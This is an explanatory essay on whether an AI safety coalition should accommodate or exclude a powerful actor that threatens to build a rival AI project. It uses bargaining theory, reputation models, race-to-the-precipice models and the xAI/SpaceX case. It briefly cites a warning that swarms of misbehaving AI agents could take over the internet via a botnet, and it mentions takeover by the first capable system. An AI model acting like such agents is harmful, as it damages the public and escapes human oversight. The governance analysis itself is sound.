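# Accommodating or excluding powerful actors who threaten to build rival AI projects

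## The choice a coalition faces

A recurring problem in AI governance is what to do about a powerful actor that will not accept the rules. A coalition that cares about safety can give the actor some of what it wants, so that it joins or stays, or go ahead without it. The decision is hardest when the actor has enough money, computer chips and skilled staff to build advanced AI alone, and threatens to do so unless it gets acceptable terms.

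Suppose four AI companies have agreed to let outside evaluators test every new model for two months before release. A fifth company, about as capable as the others, offers to sign on condition that the tests be cut to two weeks and that it get a veto over future changes to them. If the four refuse, the fifth will continue on its own without outside tests. The founders of a single laboratory can face the same kind of decision over a backer who wants control, as OpenAI's did with Elon Musk before he left in 2018. Governments can face it over a state that wants an exemption from a treaty.

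The four companies are a *coalition*, meaning a group of people, companies or states that has agreed, or is trying to agree, on safety rules or a joint project. The fifth is a *prospective rival*, a powerful actor that demands terms from the coalition and may build its own project if the coalition refuses. *Accommodation* means giving the prospective rival money, access, control or looser rules so that it joins or stays, for instance by cutting the tests to two weeks. *Exclusion* means going ahead without it, so only the four sign. *Denial* means also acting to make the excluded actor's project slower or costlier, perhaps by persuading a government to block its chip purchases.

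### Why the danger does not stay outside

Letting the fifth company leave would be riskier than in a dispute over the shape of a charging plug, where the other four would lose only some customers. An unsafe AI project creates what economists call an *externality*, a gain or harm to others who did not choose the project. If criminals use the fifth company's untested model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer although they never dealt with the company. The harm could spread much further. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company's machines would be vulnerable to such an attack even if the company had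 signed a safety agreement.

An actor that can cause such harm can also demand payment for holding back. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses a seller with a single object and several possible buyers, each of whom would suffer if a particular other buyer got it. A buyer who refuses to take part can still be harmed, depending on what the seller and the other buyers do next, so the seller can collect money even from buyers who never receive the object. Where the harm is large compared with what the object is worth to any buyer, the seller does best to sell to nobody and take payment for keeping it off the market. A prospective rival can be in a similar position, with its own AI project in place of the object. However, the result assumes that the seller can bind itself to do what it has announced, and a company that says it will build its own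 AI may have no way of doing that.

Exclusion can also make everyone hurry. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a paper on AI systems with more than one owner, describes two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned system should do. Each may then build its own, and the resulting race leaves each less time to make its system safe. The pressure to hurry depends partly on the *lead*, the time by which the coalition's project is ahead of the prospective rival's. If the four could have a certain model ready in January and the fifth could not match it before July, the lead is six months. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build AI with general, human-level abilities, treats a long lead as time the leader can later use to go more slowly.

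The actor that might build a rival project may also be the leader in AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how controls built into chips might support treaties, considers a state that is far ahead. If that state expects to win the race, values winning highly and thinks a catastrophe unlikely, it will not want an even-handed treaty, and the state behind may have to offer concessions to bring it in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise suggests that what states want from an agreement may be very sensitive to the gap between the leader and the next state. The actor asking for special terms is therefore sometimes the one whose absence would most weaken the agreement.

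### What each party has without a deal

To judge a demand, the coalition needs to know what the prospective rival would get without a deal. Its *outside option* is the best it can get alone if it leaves the bargaining for good. For the fifth company, that is the profit from its own project, less the costs and risks of running it. Its *disagreement payoff* is what it gets while bargaining continues, such as revenue from models it already sells. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls the disagreement payoff an "inside option" and explains the difference with a house sale. The seller's outside option is a fixed offer from another buyer, and taking it ends the talks. Her inside option is the benefit of living in the house each day until she and the first buyer agree.

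*An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) criticises economists for confusing what a bargainer would get by leaving with what it earns while talks continue. It reports a laboratory test of a different prediction, that an outside option has no effect on the final deal unless the bargainer would really take it. The results fit the prediction well. If they carry over to AI, a company gains little leverage from an impressive plan for a solo project when everyone can see that it would be better off inside the coalition on the terms already offered. A company that earns well while talks continue can bargain hard without such a plan.

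An announced alternative is a *pure threat* if carrying it out would also hurt the actor making it, who announces it only to change what others do. The fifth company would be making one if it said it would give its best model away to the whole world, ruining its own business, unless the four gave in. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes such threats from statements of what one would do anyway. His example of a pure threat is a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the threat works only on someone who believes it. "Accept our terms or we will build our own" can be a pure threat or a plain forecast by a company that expects to make money on its own, and much of the difficulty is that the wording is the same in both cases.

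The coalition must also consider whether a deal would hold. A *participation constraint* is the condition that joining must be worth at least as much to an actor as staying out. The fifth company meets it if, say, access to the others' safety research is worth more to it than the sales it loses during two months of tests. A *compliance constraint* is the condition that keeping the rules must be worth at least as much to a member as secretly breaking them. The company meets it only if the likely penalty for skipping a test outweighs the gain from an early release. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, includes both conditions in a model of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and calls the second an "incentive constraint". In the model, a member who cheats unnoticed still collects the reward for joining, so a generous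 offer can persuade an actor to join without removing its incentive to cheat.

### Demands and answers

A prospective rival can ask for four kinds of thing, and they carry different risks.

The coalition can offer money as a subsidy, a share of the profits or compensation for delay. This leaves the safety rules unchanged, and the coalition can pay in instalments and stop, but the recipient can use the money to buy chips. The coalition can also offer access to technology, such as computing power, software, research results or the models themselves. It can cut off computing power later, but it cannot take back what the other side has learned. Sharing control gives the other side a say in future decisions, from a right to be told about them up to a veto, and the coalition cannot yet know how much it is giving away. Loosening the rules, whether for one actor or for every member, gives up some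 of the safety that the coalition exists to provide.

The fifth company in the example wants both looser rules and control, but it may need only one of them, or neither. If it objects to long tests because they delay sales, the other four could pay it for the delay and keep the tests. Schelling noted that agreement can depend on whether the parties have a way to compensate each other, and that they may lack one where a payment would look like evidence of illegal collusion. Competing companies would have to take that legal risk seriously.

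The coalition can accept the demand as it stands. It can make a limited or conditional offer, such as a shorter test for less capable models only, a seat on the board without a veto, or access to research that ends if the company misses an inspection. Or it can exclude the actor, and either leave it alone or combine exclusion with denial. Verdier found a similar range in the nuclear case, where some states joined on the standard terms, others needed a tailored deal, and a few stayed out and faced punishment for it. Since a conditional offer can be small or large, in practice the coalition often has to decide how much to concede and on what conditions.

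### The short case for each

The case for accommodation rests on the premise that the actor will build anyway. If so, excluding it won't stop the project, and the coalition will lose any influence it might have had over how the actor builds. Getting a fifth, less careful company to test for two weeks may be worth more than two months of testing at four companies that were already careful. Membership also gives the coalition information about the actor's work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares several possible institutions for governing AI, observes that partners in a joint project would have to tell one another when a large training run was due, how long it would last, and what computing power and data it would use. A purely national project could hide all this more easily. Partners who dislike a risky decision can also threaten to withdraw,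 which makes it harder for one party to take that decision alone.

Accommodation may also reduce the number of projects racing to build AI. Competing projects have reasons to move fast and neglect safety, and Forethought expects less racing among Western projects if they merge into one. It is unsure how much less, because regulation can temper a race and companies sometimes compete to look safer. It tentatively thinks a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power in a single project. This objection applies less to a coalition that only sets common rules than to one that builds AI together. Its members remain separate competitors, which avoids much of the concentration of power but allows more racing.

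The case for exclusion is that a reluctant member can do damage inside the coalition that it could not do from outside. When every member must accept the rules, they tend to weaken towards what the least willing member will accept, and a member with a veto can keep them weak after the danger has grown. Four companies with strict tests may achieve more than five with tests too short to find anything. Members may also give away know-how. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even cooperation on safety may require a state to disclose sensitive information, and may improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. Some safety research also makes systems more useful, so a partner could use it to build faster.

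Rewarding an actor for dropping a threat may also teach others to make threats. Schelling held that protection against extortion depends on being unwilling, unavailable or unable to negotiate. A party can commit itself to a course of action by ensuring that backing out would be impossible or would hurt it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) notes that this ability lets parties trust a safety agreement but also lets them make credible threats. A threatened party can also defend itself by committing to refuse. But a coalition that has committed never to make concessions can't make a good one, for example to an actor with a fair complaint about the rules.

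### What different coalitions can enforce

A coalition's choices depend on what it can make others do. The founders of a laboratory can use contracts, shares and board votes, which courts will uphold. They can write a backer's rights into the company's constitution or buy the backer out. They can do little to keep a rival from getting what it needs to build AI, beyond protecting their own secrets and retaining their staff.

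Companies can sign contracts with one another and allow outside inspections, but competition law limits what rivals may agree about the speed of their work. This is one reason Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing AI development calls for government support. It is also one reason the industry's proposals rest partly on regulation, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. A government can turn a voluntary standard into law, which would bind even a company that refused to sign.

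States have the strongest tools for blocking a rival's project, including export controls and sanctions, but no court can reliably compel a great power, so states have to monitor one another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against building AI far more capable than people, the United States and China lead the coalition, and each keeps its own means of checking that the other complies. The draft gives most authority to these two because an agreement would achieve little without them. Neither could exclude the other and still get the treaty it wanted, whereas four companies might manage without a fifth.

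### The order of the questions

The arguments for accommodation and exclusion turn mostly on facts about the particular actor, and some of those facts matter only once others are known. A coalition can save itself trouble by asking about them in this order:

1. Would the actor really build its own project if the coalition refused, and would giving in invite more threats? If it would not build, the coalition has much less reason to pay.
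2. Would the actor be more dangerous inside the coalition or outside it? A real project is still a poor reason for concessions if membership would mainly help the actor go faster.
3. What is the least that would make joining worthwhile for the actor, and is the reduction in danger worth that much to the coalition?
4. Which concessions can the coalition safely make? The answer covers how much control to hand over, and whether to offer the standard terms, a special deal or a change in the rules for everyone.
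5. How will the coalition make the actor keep its promises once it has the money, the technology or the vote?
6. If no acceptable deal would hold, can the coalition exclude the actor in a way that lowers the danger, and would denial slow the rival project enough to justify the hostility it causes?

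## Judging whether the rival project would be built, and whether giving in invites more threats

The fifth company in the earlier example says it will carry on alone unless the other four accept its terms. Before deciding what to offer, the four need to know whether it would have done that anyway, and whether a concession would encourage others to make similar threats.

### What the actor would do if it could not bargain

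Courts face a similar problem when one party to a contract threatens to stop work unless the other pays more. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, suggests asking whether that party would still have stopped work if it had been unable to make threats. If so, its announcement was a warning, which benefits both sides because it lets them look for a better option before work stops. If the party would have kept working, the threat was "contrived", and the other side would have been better off if no one could have made it. A warning in this sense describes an outside option, and a contrived threat is roughly a pure threat.

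The test ignores how the actor words its demand and what it hopes to achieve, so a coalition can apply it without knowing the actor's motives. It does require a guess about what the actor would have done had there been no negotiation. The best evidence is usually what the actor was doing before the talks began, and whether its project would pay for itself. If the fifth company was already selling models without outside tests before anyone asked it to sign, its statement is mostly a warning. A backer who says he will found a competing laboratory unless the founders put him in charge is probably making a pure threat if he has hired nobody and has no plan for earning the money back. A show of determination should count for little. Elhauge points out that anger is easy to fake, and that people may work themselves into a real rage because it makes their threats more believable.

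A demand backed by a penalty can still pass the test. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses rent as an example. A tenant who doesn't pay faces eviction, but the landlord would evict to let the flat to someone else, so paying does not reward a threat. A company that wants compensation for a costly delay may be in the landlord's position.

Elhauge gives several reasons why someone might carry out a pure threat, even though the threatened action would have made no sense before they made the threat. They may want others to believe their next threat. They may also carry it out in stages, as when a supplier withholds goods one day at a time. The supplier loses a little each day and the customer loses a lot, so the supplier can expect the customer to give in soon. Or they may deliberately make it hard for themselves to back down. *Commitment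 in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) quotes Schelling's account of union officials who stir up their members before wage talks, so that the officials could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. The head of an AI company could do much the same by promising investors a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence.

Schelling judges whether a statement is a warning by the actor's interests just before it makes the statement. If the actor has already bought the chips by then, building may be in its interest, and its statement counts as a warning. Elhauge looks further back and asks whether it would have bought the chips with no prospect of a bargain. Both answers are useful to a coalition, because the harm from refusing depends on whether the actor will build now, while how far a concession would reward making threats depends on whether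 it would have built without the bargaining. A court can discourage pure threats by refusing to uphold the deals they produce, but a coalition of states has no such court and may have to choose between making a concession and suffering the harm.

### Actors that would build something smaller anyway

Many demands are part warning and part threat. Elhauge discusses a supplier who has agreed to sell metal castings at 50 cents each. The price of metal then rises, and the supplier refuses to deliver for less than 75 cents. Competitors facing the same metal prices charge 55 cents but would take several months to deliver. The supplier might have stopped delivering at 50 cents, so a demand for 55 could be a fair warning. The other 20 cents are a contrived threat, because the supplier would have kept delivering for a smaller increase.

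The same division works for AI projects. Left to itself, a company might spend $2 billion on a modest model for its own customers. If it threatens to spend $30 billion on a frontier model unless a coalition gives it a veto, the modest model is its outside option. A coalition that grants the veto to prevent the $30 billion project is conceding mostly to avoid something that would not have happened. It should ask how much the concession would affect the modest model, and the effect might be very small. However, the answer can change once the company has raised the $30 billion and ordered the chips, so a coalition that intends to refuse is better off saying so early.

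An actor may also be willing to build alone, but much later than it claims. Elon Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, only in 2023, five years after he left OpenAI. A concession that persuades such an actor to stay may then give some years without a rival. Those years could be valuable, but less so than preventing the rival project permanently.

### How much the threat is worth

Elhauge's test helps to classify a demand, and a model in Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) helps to measure how far the coalition has to move. Voeten asks how a superpower gets its way in a body where other states have a veto. During the Cold War, an American intervention without the United Nations Security Council's approval risked a dangerous clash with the Soviet Union. After the Cold War, that risk was smaller and the American threat to act without approval was more believable.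 The Council also became far more active. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) counts 145 resolutions between 1990 and 1998 under the part of the UN Charter that can authorise force, compared with 22 in the previous 45 years.

The model places possible policies on a line. Each party has an ideal point and loses more the further the policy lies from it. The present terms are also a point on the line, and nobody can move them within the institution unless the veto holder agrees. The superpower has one more choice, which is to act alone. It then gets its ideal policy but pays a cost, for example in money or lost support. Acting alone is credible only if that cost is smaller than the loss from staying with the present terms. In the AI case the prospective rival takes the superpower's part and the coalition takes the veto holder's. (Voeten calls the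 veto holder the "challenger", a word that the models of reputation below use for the party making trouble.)

Suppose a prospective rival would lose 0.5 by staying, because the present terms lie that far from its ideal, and 0.3 by acting alone. Its threat to leave is then credible. If the coalition moves the terms 0.2 closer to the rival's ideal, the rival loses 0.3 either way and no longer gains by leaving. The coalition need not concede more, whatever the rival demands. If the rival would instead lose 0.6 by acting alone, it would stay on the present terms, and the coalition could refuse to move. Voeten similarly finds that the ability to act alone helps a superpower reach agreements others would have vetoed, though usually not on its ideal terms.

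For the fifth company, the line can represent the length of the tests. The company wants two weeks and the coalition requires eight. If leaving would hurt the company as much as four weeks of delay beyond the two it wants, six-week tests are enough to keep it. Its demand for two weeks is like the demand for 75 cents. The comparison with the Security Council is not exact, because a superpower that intervenes settles the matter for everyone, while a company that leaves sets the rules only for itself. The other four would keep their eight-week tests and suffer the externality from the fifth company's untested models.

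The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows the cost of acting alone. Voeten also shows that uncertainty about it can lead to a break that all sides wanted to avoid. Suppose again that the present terms lie 0.5 from the rival's ideal, and that the coalition thinks the rival's cost of leaving is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. A move of 0.4 would keep the rival in either case, while a move of 0.2 would keep it only if its cost is 0.3. If a break is as bad for the coalition as moving the whole 0.5, the coalition loses 0.35 on average by offering 0.2. That is less than the 0.4 it would lose by making the safe offer, so it takes the gamble. Half the time the rival's cost is 0.1 and it leaves, although both sides would have preferred a deal with a move of 0.45. Uncertainty can also help the rival, because a coalition that fears the rival's cost is 0.3 may make concessions when the real cost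 is 0.6 and the rival would never have left.

Voeten uses the model to help explain the failure to agree over Kosovo. In 1999 the United States and its NATO allies bombed Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation, although earlier talks over Bosnia and Haiti had led to authorised action. Russia disliked many American interventions, but it had reason to prefer a deal to being bypassed, because a deal preserved the standing of the Council, where it held a veto. Voeten wrote soon after the bombing and knew the outcome, so Kosovo is more an illustration of the model than a test of it. Good Authority adds the example of Iraq, where the United States again went ahead without authorisation, and says the pattern is likely to recur.

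An AI coalition can reduce the risk of an accidental split by finding out how hard it would be for a powerful actor to build a rival project alone. An actor with a strong project has a reason to help, for example by showing its chip contracts to an auditor both sides trust. An actor that refuses to show anything may be protecting trade secrets, but the coalition can reasonably lower its estimate of the project's strength.

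### What a rival AI project needs

Much of the cost of building alone depends on things that outsiders can partly observe. The case of xAI provides a yardstick, because it began as a late rival to established laboratories and had a very rich backer. A coalition could ask:

- **Does the actor have the computing power?** Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's Colossus site in Memphis at 1.29 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, with 670,000 AI chips. Chips on order, or a site without a power supply, should count for less than chips already running.
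- **Can it pay?** Epoch AI's model puts the capital in the Memphis site at $48.7 billion. Few companies or investors can find such a sum without outside lenders, who will want to know how the project makes money.
- **Will the right people come?** xAI started with about a dozen researchers, several of them from Google and OpenAI. A rival needs some people who have trained a leading model before, and a coalition can often tell whether its own staff are leaving.
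- **How long would it take to catch up?** In February 2025, less than two years after xAI's founding, its Grok 3 model led a widely watched public ranking of chatbots. A coalition with a lead of three years could worry less about a similar newcomer than one with a lead of six months.
- **What else could it do with the same resources?** An actor that can earn more by renting out its chips than by building models gives up that income if it builds.

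The last question has become important for xAI, which has been part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Musk told staff in November the company was trailing its competitors. He reportedly said that what mattered most was how much money each chip earned. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity it ordered has arrived in December, and Google pays roughly $800 million a month. Together, these payments would total about $47 billion a year, close to the estimated capital cost of the whole Memphis site. Renting out computing power now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects.

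Money and chips took Musk's project to the frontier quickly, so a coalition that had dismissed it in 2023 would have been wrong. But by late 2026 the project had fallen behind, and SpaceX was giving up rent from competitors on every chip it devoted to it, so a coalition that had made permanent concessions to stop the project might also have regretted them. Staying at the frontier seems to take something that the first three items on the list do not fully capture.

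SpaceX's outside option could improve again. The rental agreements run to around 2029, and Lange (2026), in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors*, asks whether the tenants will keep paying or build their own data centres. If they leave, SpaceX will have many idle chips and less to lose by using them itself. It also plans to have far more chips by then. Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026), an openly optimistic investor's account, describes a path from 1.4 gigawatts in October 2026 to 10 by the end of 2027. Even if SpaceX achieves only part of that, a coalition would need to update its estimate regularly.

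### Whether one concession brings more demands

Even if the project is real and a modest concession would keep the actor in, the coalition may hesitate because others are watching and may make threats of their own. The economist Reinhard Selten studied this worry using a hypothetical chain of shops, and found his conclusion so odd that he called it a paradox.

In the story, a chain store faces possible competitors in one town after another, and can either share the market with a newcomer or fight a price war. Here the chain is a coalition facing twenty actors in turn, each of which can make a demand. If an actor makes no demand, the coalition gets 2 and the actor gets 0. If the coalition concedes to a demand, it gets 0 and the actor gets 0.5. If it refuses and has to fight, perhaps by racing against the actor's project, it gets −1 and the actor gets −0.5. It seems obvious that the coalition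 should fight early to deter the rest.

Selten reasons backward from the last actor. When the twentieth actor makes its demand, nobody is left to deter, so the coalition concedes, because conceding yields 0 and fighting yields −1. The nineteenth actor knows this, and fighting it would not change what happens with the twentieth, so the coalition concedes again. The same argument applies to each earlier actor, back to the first. Every actor therefore makes a demand and the coalition always gives in, even if it has already fought several times.

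*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the paradox by adding a little doubt. If the actors think there is a 10% chance that the coalition is tough, meaning that it would rather fight than concede, a soft coalition can benefit from pretending to be tough, because one concession would reveal that it is soft. With the payoffs above, an actor makes a demand only if it thinks the chance that the coalition is tough is below a threshold. This threshold is 50% when one actor remains and halves with each additional actor, so it is 12.5% when three remain and about 6% when four remain. The first seventeen of the twenty actors therefore make no demand. The eighteenth makes one, and a soft coalition fights it one time in three.

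Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, newcomers suspect, however slightly, that the established firm follows a simple rule such as always fighting. They also find that a reputation is more valuable the more often its owner expects to use it. In one of their examples, from the coffee trade, fierce price wars broke out when Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's brand into the eastern United States, where it competed with Maxwell House. Milgrom and Roberts think these price wars may well have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City.

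The value of a reputation for refusing therefore depends largely on how many demands an AI coalition still expects. Only a handful of companies and states can build at the frontier, which suggests that the reputation is worth less to the coalition than to a chain with shops in hundreds of towns. In the example, the reputation also deters less towards the end. It does not deter the eighteenth actor, and each of the last two keeps quiet only if the coalition has just fought the actor before it, and then only half the time. But Kreps and Wilson note that their analysis also holds for a single rival that can return repeatedly, and a coalition that expects to revise its rules every few months may face many demands from the same company.

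The prospective rival may also have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's model with uncertainty on both sides, each side may fight at a loss in the hope that the other will give up first. Onlookers can also affect whether the rival carries out its threat. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* points out that an extortionist with twenty targets may gain by punishing one, because the other nineteen learn that the threat is serious. A company bargaining with one coalition has fewer people to frighten. It also has customers, suppliers and possible partners, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that a display of uncooperative behaviour can make others less willing to cooperate.

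### When conceding is still right

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the coalition can fight as often as it likes and loses the same amount each time, but real coalitions run out of money, political support and time. In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) adds this limit to a model with two challengers and finds that giving way to one can be the best way to deter the other.

Suppose a tough coalition gains 1.5 whenever it makes a challenger back down and loses 1 whenever it fights. Fighting also weakens it, so winning a second fight would bring only half as much, 0.75. If it fights the first challenger, fighting the second is no longer worthwhile, because it would lose more than it gained. The second challenger sees this and attacks. If the coalition concedes to the first challenger, it keeps its strength, and fighting the second would still be worthwhile. The second challenger then stays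 away if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the coalition is tough. Conceding to the first challenger doesn't lower that estimate, because a tough coalition would have conceded too.

Treisman compares Britain around 1900 with Spain under Philip IV. Between 1895 and 1902 Britain gave way to the United States in three disputes, over Venezuela's border, a Central American canal and Alaska's border. In the same years it had to worry about France and Russia, and it sent 300,000 troops to the Boer War in South Africa. If weakness in one place invited attack in another, France should have pressed its claims in Africa soon after the Venezuelan dispute. But when French and British forces met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, Britain mobilised its navy and France backed down. Spain fought almost everywhere to protect its reputation. Its Italian campaigns took money from the war against the Dutch,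 where funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and later took towns and part of Brazil.

Treisman offers these histories as illustrations and says they do not test the argument. Two empires chosen because they fit the argument cannot show how often concessions work. Treisman also cites research finding only sketchy evidence that backing down makes a state look weak, but many other studies have found that a state's past behaviour affects how others treat it.

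The argument suggests that a concession is safer when fighting would drain the coalition's resources, a more serious challenger is waiting, and onlookers can see that even a determined coalition would have given way. For example, a coalition might accept slightly shorter tests for one company and save its influence with governments for a dispute with a larger, less careful developer. But Treisman makes an exception for a challenger that wants to destroy its opponent in one go, because there would be no later contest to save strength for. A demand for a veto over all future safety rules may come close to this, since granting it could leave the coalition with little to defend.

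The actor making the demand can also reduce the problem. *Goliath's Curse* (2010), a study of military threats, argues that a threatener can make up for the target's loss of reputation by demanding less or by offering something in return. Powerful states tend to underestimate that loss and offer too little, so their threats fail. The study's example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. A coalition facing a very powerful company might therefore benefit from explaining how much the precedent worries it, since the company may be willing to ask for less.

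Another option is to refuse excessive demands only some of the time. Suppose two people will receive 12 coins only if they agree on how to divide them, and one insists on 7. If the other accepts with a probability just under six in seven, the person demanding 7 can expect slightly less than 6 coins, and would have done better to ask for half. But the refusals have to be real, and in the case of AI, a refusal may lead to a dangerous project that a small concession would have prevented.

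### Paying for conduct or paying for silence

The precedent also depends on what the coalition requires in return for its concessions. It can require the actor to drop its threat or shelve its project, or to adopt safety practices that outsiders can verify, such as letting evaluators test each new model.

Paying a company to drop its plans is easier to exploit than paying it to run tests. Anyone who can describe a plausible future project can ask to be paid to drop it, perhaps without having any chips or staff. The coalition may also struggle to confirm that a company has abandoned its plans. Payment for tests goes only to a developer with something to test, and it can stop when the tests stop. Elhauge offers a related reason to prefer payment for tests. If a change would leave the two sides better off in total, one side can obtain it by offering the other a share of the gain, without any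 threats. A coalition could announce in advance that any developer that meets its standard will get access to shared safety research and help with the cost of testing. A company that accepts gains nothing by threatening, because it could have had the same terms by asking.

An actor could still plan a reckless project to get paid for making it safer. This temptation is strongest if the payment depends on how dangerous the original plan was. The coalition can weaken it by paying all developers the same for the same conduct, including those who were careful all along, though that costs more. A published offer will not satisfy everyone, since an actor with a very good outside option may want more than the standard payment, and one that wants control may not care about the payment at all. The coalition then has to decide whether a special deal is worth the precedent it would set, which depends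 partly on how much danger the deal would remove.

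## Comparing the danger with the actor inside and outside

A coalition that takes a prospective rival's project seriously must still judge whether accommodating the actor would make a catastrophe less likely. Bringing the actor in removes a competitor, but the terms of the deal may make the coalition's own work more dangerous.

Let *A* be the risk of catastrophe if the coalition goes ahead alone and no rival project appears. Let *I* be the risk with the actor inside, on terms it would accept, and *R* the total risk if the actor builds outside. If *q* is the probability that the actor builds after a refusal, exclusion carries a risk of *qR* + (1 − *q*)*A*. Accommodation is safer when *I* is lower than that, which happens if

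*q* > (*I* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*)

The top of the fraction is the danger that accommodation adds. The bottom is the danger that a rival project adds.

### A worked example

Suppose the coalition would run a 5% risk of catastrophe alone, and a 9% risk if it admitted the actor and diluted its rules. If the actor builds outside, the coalition hurries and its own risk rises to 8%, while the rival project adds a separate risk of 12%. The probability that both projects avoid catastrophe is 0.92 × 0.88, or about 81%, so the combined risk is about 19%.

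Accommodation adds 4 percentage points of risk and a rival project adds just over 14, so accommodation is safer only if the probability that the excluded actor builds a rival project exceeds about 28%. If that probability is 20%, exclusion carries a risk of about 8% and is the safer choice. If it is 50%, exclusion carries a risk of about 12%, and the coalition could weaken its rules much further before exclusion became safer.

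The coalition can estimate that probability from the answers to the earlier questions about chips, money and staff. If the actor would probably build a smaller project than it threatens, the coalition should also lower its estimate of the rival project's risk.

### Which estimate decides the answer

A real coalition could easily misjudge any of these risks by a couple of percentage points. The table shows how the 28% threshold moves when one estimate changes by two points and the others stay the same.

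| Estimate | Threshold if two points lower | Threshold if two points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the actor inside (9%) | 14% | 43% |
| Coalition's risk alone (5%) | 37% | 17% |
| Coalition's own risk while racing (8%) | 33% | 25% |
| Rival project's risk (12%) | 33% | 25% |

The most important quantity is how much the terms of entry would raise the risk above the coalition's risk alone. The coalition has some control over this. If it could bring the actor in on terms that raised the risk only to 6%, accommodation would be worthwhile whenever the probability that the actor would build a rival project if excluded exceeded 7%. Negotiating the terms may therefore be more useful than estimating precisely how reckless the actor would be alone.

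General optimism or pessimism about AI has little effect on the threshold. If all four risks are halved, the threshold is still about 28%, and if all four are doubled, it is 31%. So two members who disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is could still agree about whether to let the actor in.

The assumption that the two projects fail independently matters more than any single row of the table. The projects might use similar methods and share a hidden flaw. If the rival's project failed whenever the coalition's did, the combined risk would be 12% instead of 19%, and the threshold would rise to 57%. Alternatively, only the first project to finish may be able to cause a catastrophe, because it determines what happens afterwards. If each is equally likely to be first, the risk is 10% and the threshold is 80%. A coalition that fears a takeover by the first very capable system should therefore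 be less willing to make concessions for a rival's membership than one that fears accidents from every additional project.

### How competition raises the coalition's own risk

The example assumes that competition raises the coalition's own risk from 5% to 8%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) derive such an effect from a model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. Here *e*, called enmity, is 0 for teams that do not mind who wins and 1 for teams that think losing is as bad as a disaster.

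Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

*s* = μ/(*en*)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, the teams take every precaution and the chance is zero.

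With μ at 3 and enmity at 1, merging two of five teams lowers the chance of disaster from 40% to 25%. Cutting enmity by a fifth while keeping all five teams has the same effect, because enmity and the number of teams enter the equation only as a product. The coalition may therefore get much of the gain from a merger without merging if it can make the prospective rival less afraid of losing, for instance by promising it a share of the benefits.

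When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead over the second team, divided by enmity. A leader ahead by 0.3 takes every precaution if enmity is 0.3, but only half of them if enmity is 0.6. On average, disaster is more likely with this knowledge than with complete ignorance. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this result by finding that news about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

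More teams can be safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. With μ at 1, it is 56% with two teams and 72% with five. Most of the model's results favour fewer teams, as does other work on competition in AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

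A coalition can use the model to estimate its own risk while racing, but not the risk with the actor inside. In the model, a merged team chooses its safety level like any other team. It does not have to accept shorter tests or a veto as a condition of merging, yet these terms determine whether accommodation is worth it.

### Rivals that are only a little behind

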